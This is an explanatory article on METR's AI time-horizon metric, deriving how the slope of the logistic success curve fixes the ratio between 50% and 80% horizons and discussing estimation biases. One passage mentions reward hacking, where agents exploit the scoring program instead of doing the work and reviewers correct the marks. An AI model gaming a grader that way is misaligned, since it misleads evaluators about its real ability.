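# The slope of AI success curves and the gap between 50% and 80% time horizons

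## Time horizons and the success curve behind them

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task that it completes with a given probability, where length is the working time a skilled person needs for the task. If a model succeeds on half of its attempts at tasks that take people two hours, its 50% horizon is two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested models released since 2019 and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

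METR now publishes two time horizons for each model, one at 50% success and one at 80%. The 80% horizon is shorter because success rates fall as tasks get longer; in the 2025 paper it was four to six times shorter. METR fits one curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success changes with the time a task takes a human, and reads both horizons from it. The gap between the horizons therefore depends on how steeply the curve falls.

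### From timed people to scored runs

People and AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see the output. The people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. METR times their attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times on a task are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicted the models' results better.

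Dropping failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. The bias is probably worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded. However, some of those failures are weak evidence of difficulty, because METR's pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to another task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for failed attempts and found that the models' horizons were 28–47% longer.

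Each agent then tries each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's current procedure. A scoring program marks every run. Many tasks are pass or fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a threshold at human level and counts anything below it as a failure. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct the marks. The resulting table has one row per run, with the task's human time and a 1 for success or 0 for failure.

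### The task suites

The first suite, TH1.0, had 170 tasks from three sources:

- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.
- RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine learning research. METR rates all of them at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.
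- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single steps of one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. METR wrote these so that it could measure models as weak as GPT-2.

Many tasks are variants of one another. Making a three-by-three crossword and a five-by-five crossword belong to the same task family, and a model that can do one can probably do the other. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, to stop large families from dominating. A family of nine therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

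In January 2026, METR replaced this suite with TH1.1, adding 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removing 15 and revising 53. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 79 task families in the new suite. They report that experts estimated 29% of its human times because METR had no valid timings for those tasks.

| | TH1.0 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
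| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Task families | 46 in HCAST, 5 in SWAA | 79 in all |
| Human times that are estimates | 21 of 169 | 29% |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |

The scale is weakest at the long end. Twenty-six of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 have estimated times, and no task runs past 30 hours. The strongest models had reached horizons of 16 hours by May 2026, and METR warns that horizons above that level are unreliable on this suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

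A horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite. The move to TH1.1 raised the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that of the first GPT-4 by 35%, though neither model had changed. Most of the new values still fell within the old confidence intervals, which were wide.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

METR's curve is a straight line when success is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are successes divided by failures. An agent that passes 80 runs out of 100 has a success probability of 0.8, odds of 80/20 = 4, and log-odds of ln 4 = 1.386. An agent that passes half its runs has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and one that passes 20 in 100 has odds of ¼ and log-odds of −1.386.

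A straight line drawn through probabilities eventually predicts values below 0 or above 1. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. They also stretch the ends of the probability range. Going from 50% to 80% is an increase of 1.386 units, and going from 80% to 99% adds another 3.2.

### The fitted formula

Logistic regression is the standard method for fitting a straight line to log-odds when the data are passes and failures. METR uses the logarithm of human time as the predictor, so equal steps along the axis are equal ratios of length, and going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. The formula in Kwa and colleagues amounts to

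ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h50 − ln t)

where p is the probability of success and t is the task's human time. The fit supplies two numbers for each model. One is h50, the 50% horizon: when t equals h50 the right-hand side is zero, and log-odds of zero mean even chances. The other is the slope β, the fall in log-odds for each unit of ln t. In terms of odds the same formula is simpler still, since the odds of success are (h50 / t) raised to the power β.

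Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. With β = 1, its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. With β = 0.5, the horizon is the same but the curve is much flatter.

| Human time | Odds (β = 1) | Log-odds (β = 1) | Success rate (β = 1) | Success rate (β = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 min | 8 | 2.079 | 89% | 74% |
| 15 min | 4 | 1.386 | 80% | 67% |
| 30 min | 2 | 0.693 | 67% | 59% |
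| 60 min | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | −0.693 | 33% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 0.25 | −1.386 | 20% | 33% |

The model with the steeper success curve has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The model with the flatter curve succeeds less than 80% of the time even on tasks of seven and a half minutes, but it does better on four-hour tasks. Someone who saw only their 50% horizons would think the two models were equally capable.

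The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, which uses right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. METR fixes the difficulty in advance as the logarithm of human time and estimates only the ability, so horizons are in minutes and hours, and one model's horizon does not depend on how other models performed. METR also gives each agent its own slope, whereas item response theory usually gives one to each question.

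A time horizon can be defined without assuming a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve as the expected success rate on a task drawn at random from those of a given human time. The horizon at any level q is the human time at which the curve equals q, provided the curve keeps falling as human time increases. The logistic formula is one guess at the curve's shape, and they get better predictions on the TH1.1 data with a more flexible formula.

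### Two conventions for the slope

Nguyen and Fithian write METR's formula with a logarithm to base 2, as log-odds = α − β log₂ t. Their β is the fall in log-odds each time human time doubles. Kwa and colleagues use the same letter and write "log" without giving a base. It helps to keep β for the slope per natural-log unit and to write b for the slope per doubling. A doubling adds ln 2, or 0.693, to ln t, and so

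b = 0.693 × β, or β = 1.443 × b.

In the base-2 version, the intercept α equals b × log₂ h50, so h50 = 2^(α/b).

Confusing a slope per doubling with a slope per natural-log unit can cause large errors. A reported slope of 0.6 puts the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon if the unit is a doubling, and at about a tenth if it is a natural-log unit.

### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Many readers misread it as how long the model can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

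A model can complete some tasks longer than its time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 paper but completed several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* wrongly describes the horizon in one line as the longest task a model can do, but then explains the regression correctly.

A 50% time horizon describes an agent's average success across tasks of that length, and the agent's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

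The people whose times are used as the human baseline also start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. On a handful of issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. Measured against the maintainers' times, the same agents would have much shorter horizons. METR expects horizons to vary even more between fields of work, by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

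### Why 50%, and why 80%

The statistical case for using 50% is strong because a pass-or-fail run is most informative when its result is hardest to predict. In a logistic model, the information one run provides about the log-odds is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This is 0.25 at 50% success, 0.16 at 80% and about 0.01 at 99%, so estimating the log-odds equally precisely takes about 25 times as many runs at 99% as at 50%.

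Faulty tasks also distort horizons more at high success levels. If 2% of tasks have a broken scorer that rejects every answer, then for the model above with β = 1, the measured 50% horizon falls by 4% and the 80% horizon by 10%. A 99% horizon no longer exists, because the model cannot pass more than 98% of tasks at any length. METR gives much the same reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend on a few faulty ones.

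The 50% horizon also depends less on the choice of curve than the 80% horizon does. In a research note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative fits lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% but raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

A 50% success rate is an odd standard for practical work, because a person who gives a model two-hour tasks at that rate has to find and redo half of them. Kwa and colleagues similarly concluded from their 80% figures that models that sometimes complete hard tasks cannot reliably complete ones of moderate length. Critics of the trend also use the 80% threshold. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses it to compare OpenAI's data on its internal work with extrapolations of METR's chart, and finds that the real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026. The 80% threshold is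 still a compromise, because one failure in five is too many for a lot of jobs, but a couple of hundred tasks are too few to measure much higher success rates well.

METR tells those who want 95% or 99% time horizons that the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar, so the trend at higher success rates should be similar too. On a logistic curve, this follows only if the slope β stays the same from one generation of models to the next.

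## How the slope fixes the ratio between horizons

Solving METR's curve for the task length gives the horizon at any success level. In terms of odds, the curve is

p / (1 − p) = (h50 / t)^β

Let p be the success rate of interest and h_p the task length at which the model reaches it. Put h_p in place of t and raise both sides to the power 1/β:

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β) = h50 / h_p

Then solve for h_p, which turns the fraction over:

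h_p = h50 × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

Since (1 − p)/p equals 1/p − 1, this is the general formula that METR gives in its note on modelling assumptions:

h_p = h50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h50 whatever the slope. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals ¼, and therefore

h50 / h80 = 4^(1/β)

The 4 is the odds of success at 80%. The odds are 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, so the 90% horizon is 9^(1/β) times shorter than the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 99^(1/β) times shorter. The formula also works below 50%. A model's 20% horizon is 4^(1/β) times longer than its 50% horizon, the same factor by which its 80% horizon is shorter.

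### Why ability drops out

The ratio between horizons depends only on β. A model with a 50% horizon of ten minutes and a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours have the same ratio if their curves are equally steep. If the ratio is 5, their 80% horizons are two minutes and two hours. When a new model improves on an old one with the same slope, the curve moves to the right on the logarithmic axis, and the horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% all grow by the same factor.

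The slope fixes the ratio only if log-odds of success fall in a straight line as log task time increases. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the line to curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. With a curve like that, the ratio depends on ability even if all models share one slope parameter. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 minutes is barely more likely to succeed at two-minute tasks than at 30-minute ones, so its 80% horizon is probably below two minutes, which would make the ratio more than 20. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could have an 80% horizon of three hours, well above the flat stretch, for a ratio of about five.

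### Ratios for a range of slopes

The log-odds of success fall by b with each doubling of human time. They fall by 1.386 between 80% and 50% success, so the two horizons are 1.386/b doublings apart. The 90% horizon is 2.197/b doublings below the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 4.595/b doublings below it.

| Slope per doubling (b) | β | h50 / h80 | h50 / h90 | h50 / h99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
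| 0.25 | 0.36 | 47 | 440 | 340,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 11 | 45 | 2,900 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 6.8 | 21 | 580 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 5.0 | 13 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 1.01 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 95 |
| 1.0 | 1.44 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 24 |

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope on the first task suite at roughly 0.6 per doubling, which fits the horizon ratios in the original paper. At that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, a 90% horizon of 9.5 minutes and a 99% horizon of 36 seconds.

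The first row shows a slope of 0.25, which METR uses as a cutoff. At this slope, the odds of failure rise by only 28% when a task becomes twice as long. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of two and a half minutes and a 99% horizon of about a fiftieth of a second. If more than half of the models on a benchmark have slopes below 0.25, METR leaves the benchmark out of its main analysis because it considers the link between human time and success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful.

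A ratio of 4 corresponds to β = 1, or 0.693 per doubling. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses this ratio as a quick test, because a logistic curve with a ratio of 4 or more is compatible with an agent that fails at a constant rate within each task.

### Recovering the slope from two horizons

METR's headline figures are horizons, but anyone who has both of a model's horizons can work out its slope. Taking logarithms of h50/h80 = 4^(1/β) and rearranging gives

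β = ln 4 / ln(h50 / h80)

In December 2025, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, as cited in the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot*. Another LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, gives the ratio of the model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon as 10.64, so the 80% horizon was about 27 minutes. The natural logarithm of 10.64 is 2.365, so β is 1.386/2.365 = 0.586. Equivalently, 27 minutes has to double 3.41 times to reach 4 hours 49 minutes, so the slope is 1.386/3.41 = 0.41 per doubling.

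The formula applies only to two point estimates from the same logistic fit, not to the ends of confidence intervals, such as the 1 hour 49 minutes and 20 hours 25 minutes that METR gave for Opus 4.5 at 50%. METR gets its intervals by resampling the tasks and runs many times and fitting a new curve each time. The upper limits at 50% and 80% generally come from different resamples, so their ratio does not come from a single fitted curve.

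### Small errors in a shallow slope

Write R for the horizon ratio. Then R = 4^(1/β) = e^(1.386/β), and differentiating with respect to β gives

dR/dβ = −(1.386 / β²) × R

The minus sign means that a steeper slope gives a smaller ratio. Because 1.386/β is the same as ln R, dividing both sides by R gives a simpler rule for percentage errors:

dR/R = −ln R × (dβ/β)

A 1% error in the slope changes the ratio R by about ln R per cent, which is 1.0% at a slope of 1.0 per doubling, 1.6% at 0.6 and 3.8% at 0.25. The same absolute error is also a larger percentage of a shallow slope than of a steep one. The next table shows the effect of making the slope 0.05 too shallow while keeping the 50% horizon fixed.

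| True slope per doubling | True h50 / h80 | Ratio with slope 0.05 too low | Error in h80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | −5% |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.7 | −14% |
| 0.4 | 11 | 16 | −29% |
| 0.25 | 47 | 122 | −62% |

Horizons at higher success levels are even more sensitive to errors in the slope, because the same rule applies to a larger ratio. If the true slope is 0.6, an estimate that is 10% too shallow raises the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon from 5.0 to 5.9, and the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon from 202 to 364.

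In a real fit, changing the slope also moves the 50% horizon. Suppose it is clear from the data that a model completes two-thirds of two-hour tasks, but the slope is uncertain. The odds of success at two hours are 2 to 1, so the 50% horizon is two hours multiplied by 2^(1/β) and the 80% horizon is two hours divided by 2^(1/β). With β = 1, the horizons are 4 hours and 1 hour. With β = 0.6, they are 6 hours 21 minutes and 38 minutes. The flatter curve gives a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% horizon for the same success rate on two-hour tasks.

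METR saw the same effect in an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, which occasionally fails tasks that take people only a few minutes. Changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The horizon ratio fell from about ten to about four, so the slope steepened from roughly 0.4 to roughly 0.65 per doubling.

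### Horizons at 95% and 99%

The formula gives a horizon for any success level, even where there are hardly any data. On a logistic curve, each halving of task length divides the odds of failure by the same number, however short the task already is, so the predicted success rate soon gets close to 100%. Other curves match the logistic at middling success rates but have quite different tails.

METR tried two such alternatives, among others. One multiplies the logistic success rate by 0.995, so the predicted failure rate is at least 1 in 200 even on trivial tasks. The other replaces the logistic function with a Cauchy curve, p = ½ + arctan(x)/π, where x = β × (ln h50 − ln t). With the same β, the Cauchy and logistic curves differ by less than three percentage points between 20% and 80% success. The table gives the horizon ratios for all three curves at β = 0.87, which corresponds to 0.6 per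 doubling on the plain logistic.

| Success level | Logistic | Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | Cauchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 13 | 13 | 35 |
| 95% | 30 | 33 | 1,500 |
| 99% | 200 | 440 | about 10^16 |

The Cauchy figure for 99% is absurd, and the Cauchy curve was not among the fits that did well when METR tested them on task families left out of the fitting. The logistic with a ceiling of 0.995 is harder to dismiss, because it predicted the left-out results about as well as the plain logistic did, yet its 99% horizon is less than half as long. METR chose 0.995 loosely, from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. With a ceiling of 99%, the curve would never reach 99%, so there would be no 99% horizon.

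The available tasks are not enough to determine which tail is right. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the logistic curve puts the 99% horizon at 36 seconds, which falls in the gap between the longest SWAA tasks and the shortest HCAST tasks in the first suite. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between these two sets, which consist of different kinds of work. An evaluator would need about 300 independent tasks of one length, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate at that length exceeds 99%. TH1.1 has only 228 tasks across all lengths.

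An 80% horizon is much better supported, but it still depends on the statistical model. Moss (2026) uses a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

### One fit, two horizons

METR reads both horizons from one curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. Every run affects both h50 and β, whether the task takes a few seconds or 16 hours. Once the 50% horizon is known, the 80% horizon adds only the slope. Once both are known, a 90% horizon from the same fit would add no information.

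Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. This match is evidence that slopes had no strong trend over those years. The 80% trend does not independently confirm the growth rate, because any fault in the tasks or human times that shifted all the curves together would shift both trends. If METR fitted one slope to all models, as it did in one of its alternative analyses, the two doubling times would have to be identical.

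METR checked the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 without assuming a logistic curve. It used a local regression, which estimates the success rate at each task length from the nearest half of the data and gives the closest tasks the most weight. Working back from METR's published corrections for noise gives an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes by this method and about 70 minutes with the standard logistic. A logistic with a slope shared by all models gave about 96 minutes. The local estimate supports the standard figure for this one model, but it comes from the same runs and would share any errors in the human times.

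Nguyen and Fithian scored 80% horizons directly on tasks held out from the fitting. Their rule adds a penalty of 0.8 points for each failure on a task shorter than the claimed horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer task. If success falls steadily with length, the expected penalty is lowest when the claimed horizon is the true one, because the two kinds of error add equal penalties on average at 80% success. They compared four ways of fitting the curve. The two that let it bend had the best scores at 80%, followed by the straight line with a shared slope. METR's standard method, which gives each model its own slope, came last.

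## How the slope is estimated and what distorts it

METR fits a separate logistic regression to each model's results using maximum likelihood, the usual method, which chooses the 50% horizon and slope that make those results most probable. The slope is harder to estimate than the 50% horizon. Several features of the data make the fitted curves too flat, which lowers 80% horizons and, for the strongest models, raises 50% horizons.

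### The weighted likelihood

For each model, METR looks for the values of h50 and β that maximise

Σ w × [S × ln p + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all tasks. S is the share of the model's runs on a task that succeeded, p is the success rate the curve predicts for a task of that length, and w is the task's weight, which is 1/√n for a task in a family of n. The bracket is largest when p equals S. If a model passes six runs out of eight, S is 0.75, and the bracket equals −0.56 for a prediction of 75%, −0.69 for 50% and −0.79 for 95%. Because S is a share, a task with eight runs counts no more than a task with six.

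Setting the derivatives to zero gives two conditions that hold at the maximum:

Σ w × (S − p) = 0

Σ w × (S − p) × ln t = 0

Under the first condition, the curve predicts the same weighted total of successes as the model achieved. Under the second, the predicted successes have the same average log length as the real ones. For a given suite, the fitted curve therefore depends only on the model's weighted total of successes and the average log length of the tasks it got right.

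An analyst who fixes the slope in advance needs only the first condition, so the overall success rate determines the horizon. *how to game the metr plot* assumes the same slope for every model and recovers METR's exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy, without using data on which tasks the model passed.

The fit has only two adjustable numbers, so a change at one end of the curve moves the other end too. Suppose a model passes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, and each length has equal weight. The fitted slope β is 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes and the 50% horizon is one hour. If the model then improves only on four-hour tasks, from 20% to 50%, the slope falls to 0.47, the 50% horizon rises to 2 hours 32 minutes, and the 80% horizon falls to 8 minutes, even though the model still passes 80% of 15-minute tasks.

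In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that better results on tasks at a model's 20% horizon can lower its 80% horizon. METR suggests replacing the logistic with a spline (a flexible curve made of joined pieces) that never rises with task length. It had not done this partly because it wanted methods that people could easily understand, and partly because the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought".

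### Confidence intervals

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data many times to see how much the result varies. Each round draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and runs within each chosen task, recalculates the weights and fits a new curve. The middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval.

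The bootstrap needs to draw whole families and tasks because results within them are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent and the baseline curve were right, the figure would be about 60%. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of eight different tasks, and a bootstrap that drew only runs would give confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

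The intervals cover uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from random variation between runs. They leave out errors in the human times and in the shape of the curve, because every resample uses the same times and formula.

### The penalty that METR removed in March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code maximised ten times the log-likelihood minus a penalty of β², which favoured flat curves over steep ones. Statisticians often add such penalties to avoid extreme estimates when data are scarce, but METR describes this one as a mistake. The code now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of ten, so the penalty has no practical effect.

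The penalty lowered 80% horizons for models of all abilities, but its effect on 50% horizons depended on how strong the model was. A strong model passes most of the suite, so when the penalty flattens its curve, predicted success falls on many short tasks. The curve then has to rise on long tasks to keep the predicted total right, which pushes the 50% horizon up. For a weak model, which fails most of the suite, flattening pushes the 50% horizon down. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Older models' 50% horizons changed less than those of recent models, but their 80% horizons changed more.

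Figures that METR published before March 2026 still contain this error, including its December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon ratio of 10.64.

### Failures on easy tasks

The curves are probably still too flat, because models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. A failure where the curve predicts success with probability p reduces the log-likelihood by −ln(1 − p). On METR's curve this equals ln(1 + odds), and the odds are (h50/t)^β. For a task far below the horizon the odds are large, so

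cost of a failure ≈ β × ln(h50 / t)

The penalty for a failure keeps growing as tasks get shorter, and it is proportional to the slope. Flattening the curve therefore reduces the penalty for failures on very short tasks, even if it makes the fit worse elsewhere. In METR's example, the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of tasks and the model achieves 90%. The average penalty per task is then 0.69, the same as if the curve had predicted 50%.

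The logistic curve has a thin tail, meaning that it predicts a tiny failure rate on very short tasks. A thick-tailed curve predicts a higher failure rate on these tasks, so occasional failures on them have less influence on the slope.

An example shows how a few unexpected failures can affect the fit. Suppose a model has a true slope of β = 1 and a 50% horizon of one hour, and the suite has equal numbers of tasks lasting 14 seconds, 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. The true curve predicts 99.6% success on the 14-second tasks. The table shows the fit when the model passes only 95% of them and its other results match the curve exactly.

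| Tasks in the suite | Success on 14-second tasks | h50 | h80 | h50 / h80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 seconds to 4 hours | 99.6% | 60 min | 15 min | 4.0 |
| 14 seconds to 4 hours | 95% | 56 min | 8.5 min | 6.6 |
| 14 seconds to 1 hour | 95% | 86 min | 7.7 min | 11 |

In the full suite, the extra failures nearly halve the 80% horizon but hardly change the 50% horizon. Without the four-hour tasks, no data constrain the long-task end of the curve, and the 50% horizon rises by 43%. The shorter suite would give the correct horizons if there were no extra failures.

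Claude Opus 4.6 is in a similar position to the model in the last row, because its horizon is close to the end of METR's suite. This is probably why its 50% horizon fell by three hours when METR counted its failures on easy tasks as successes. The same change did not substantially change any other model's 50% horizon.

The failures responsible are probably on HCAST tasks of one to 15 minutes. METR found that leaving out SWAA, which has the shortest tasks (30 seconds at most for people), changed horizons by less than 10%. The HCAST tasks overlap with the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that success hardly depends on length.

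### Noise in the human times

METR's fit treats every human time as exact, but the times are uncertain, and random errors in a predictor flatten the slope of a regression. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times METR overestimated, so models pass more of them than they would if the times were right. Some tasks with short recorded times take much longer, so models fail more of them than the recorded times would suggest. Both effects make success seem to depend less on task length than it does.

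METR estimated the size of the errors from tasks that several people had completed. It assumed that each person's time is the task's true time multiplied by a log-normal error. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural-log units, so about 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of the truth. Averaging over several people reduces the error. METR also compared expert estimates with timings on tasks that had both. It found a standard deviation of 1.05, which puts 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Estimates may be less accurate for tasks that nobody managed to complete, since METR has no timings to check those against.

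For a straight-line regression, statisticians have a simple formula for the flattening:

measured slope = true slope × V / (V + N)

Here V is the variance of the true log times and N is the variance of the errors. If true task lengths were spread evenly on a log scale from one minute to 30 hours, V would be 4.7. If every task's length were an expert estimate, N would be 1.05² = 1.1, and the estimated slope would shrink by a fifth. A true slope of 0.6 per doubling would be estimated as 0.49, and the horizon ratio would rise from 5.0 to 7.2. If every length were instead based on two successful timings, the ratio would rise only to 5.5. The formula slightly understates the effect on a logistic curve.

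The 80% horizon is especially sensitive to tasks whose recorded times are too short. A four-hour task that METR lists as 30 minutes adds failures at a length where a good model should nearly always succeed. The 50% horizons of the strongest models are more sensitive to long tasks whose recorded times are too long. As a rough check on this second kind of error, METR capped all recorded times at eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, while 80% horizons changed less.

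METR also tried a correction called SIMEX, short for simulation-extrapolation. Nobody can remove the noise from the human times, but an analyst can add more noise and see how the horizons respond. METR added errors with λ times the variance that it believed was already there, for several values of λ. It created 200 noisy datasets for each value, fitted the curve to each, and then found the k that best fits

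horizon with added noise / original horizon = e^(kλ)

At λ = −1 the formula removes as much noise as the data contain, so the corrected horizon is the original multiplied by e^(−k). METR added no noise to the SWAA times, which it had collected differently.

For the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, k is about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance raises the horizon by 56% on average. Removing the noise lowers it by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but raises the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. Noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but it lowered the 80% horizons of models of all abilities.

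These corrections are very uncertain because they extrapolate beyond anything METR could simulate. When METR doubled the noise, the 95% range for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from no change to a 150% increase. For frontier models, METR cannot rule out corrections anywhere from zero to a 60% cut in the 50% horizon, and from zero to a 50% increase in the 80% horizon.

ErnestScribbler used a different method to carry the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, allowing for failed attempts, tasks with few timings and tasks with only an estimate. The confidence intervals widened by only 14%, probably because the choice of tasks already made them wide. A systematic error would matter much more. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 up or down. But an error that multiplies every human time by the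 same factor would not change the slope, because it only shifts the curve sideways. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Some errors in the human times steepen the curve instead of flattening it. METR discards failed human attempts, which probably understates the times of long tasks the most. This compresses the long end of the time axis, so success appears to fall faster than it does. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger people worked on the harder tasks, but lacked the data to test it. That would also make the times for those tasks too short and the fitted slopes too steep. Both biases would make the published gap between the horizons too narrow.

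### Too few long tasks

METR can estimate a model's 50% horizon well only if the suite contains tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the resulting 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate of 12 hours and more than twice the length of the longest task, so it can only come from the assumed shape of the curve.

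Because so few tasks are beyond a strong model's horizon, its slope is estimated mainly from tasks that it usually passes. Unexpected failures on these tasks have the most influence on the fit. The upper part of the curve then determines the lower part, so if the curve is too flat at the top, the estimated 50% horizon is too high.

Adding long tasks helps constrain the curve. METR (2026) reports in its announcement of TH1.1 that the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The far longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues should constrain the curve further. However, Newsroom America describes the lengths of these tasks as estimates, and noise in task lengths flattens the slope.

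Having too few tasks can also make a horizon too short. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks in the first suite, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. *how to game the metr plot* attributes this to the two-to-four-hour range, which had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The model failed all six, which pulled the fitted curve below its actual results on tasks between 30 minutes and two hours. These failures must also have made the curve steeper, since failing long tasks lowers the average length of the tasks a model passes. A METR employee replied to the post that other kinds of curve still give an exponential trend in horizons, so the problem affects individual models more than the trend.

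### Public and private tasks

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 (one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench problems) have public instructions and solutions, so a developer could train a model on them by accident or on purpose. When METR refitted the curves without these tasks, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%. The 80% horizons changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse.

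Opus 4.6 was the exception at the 50% level. Its horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, where it did far better than Opus 4.5:

| RE-Bench problem | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a small chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Code contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
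| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

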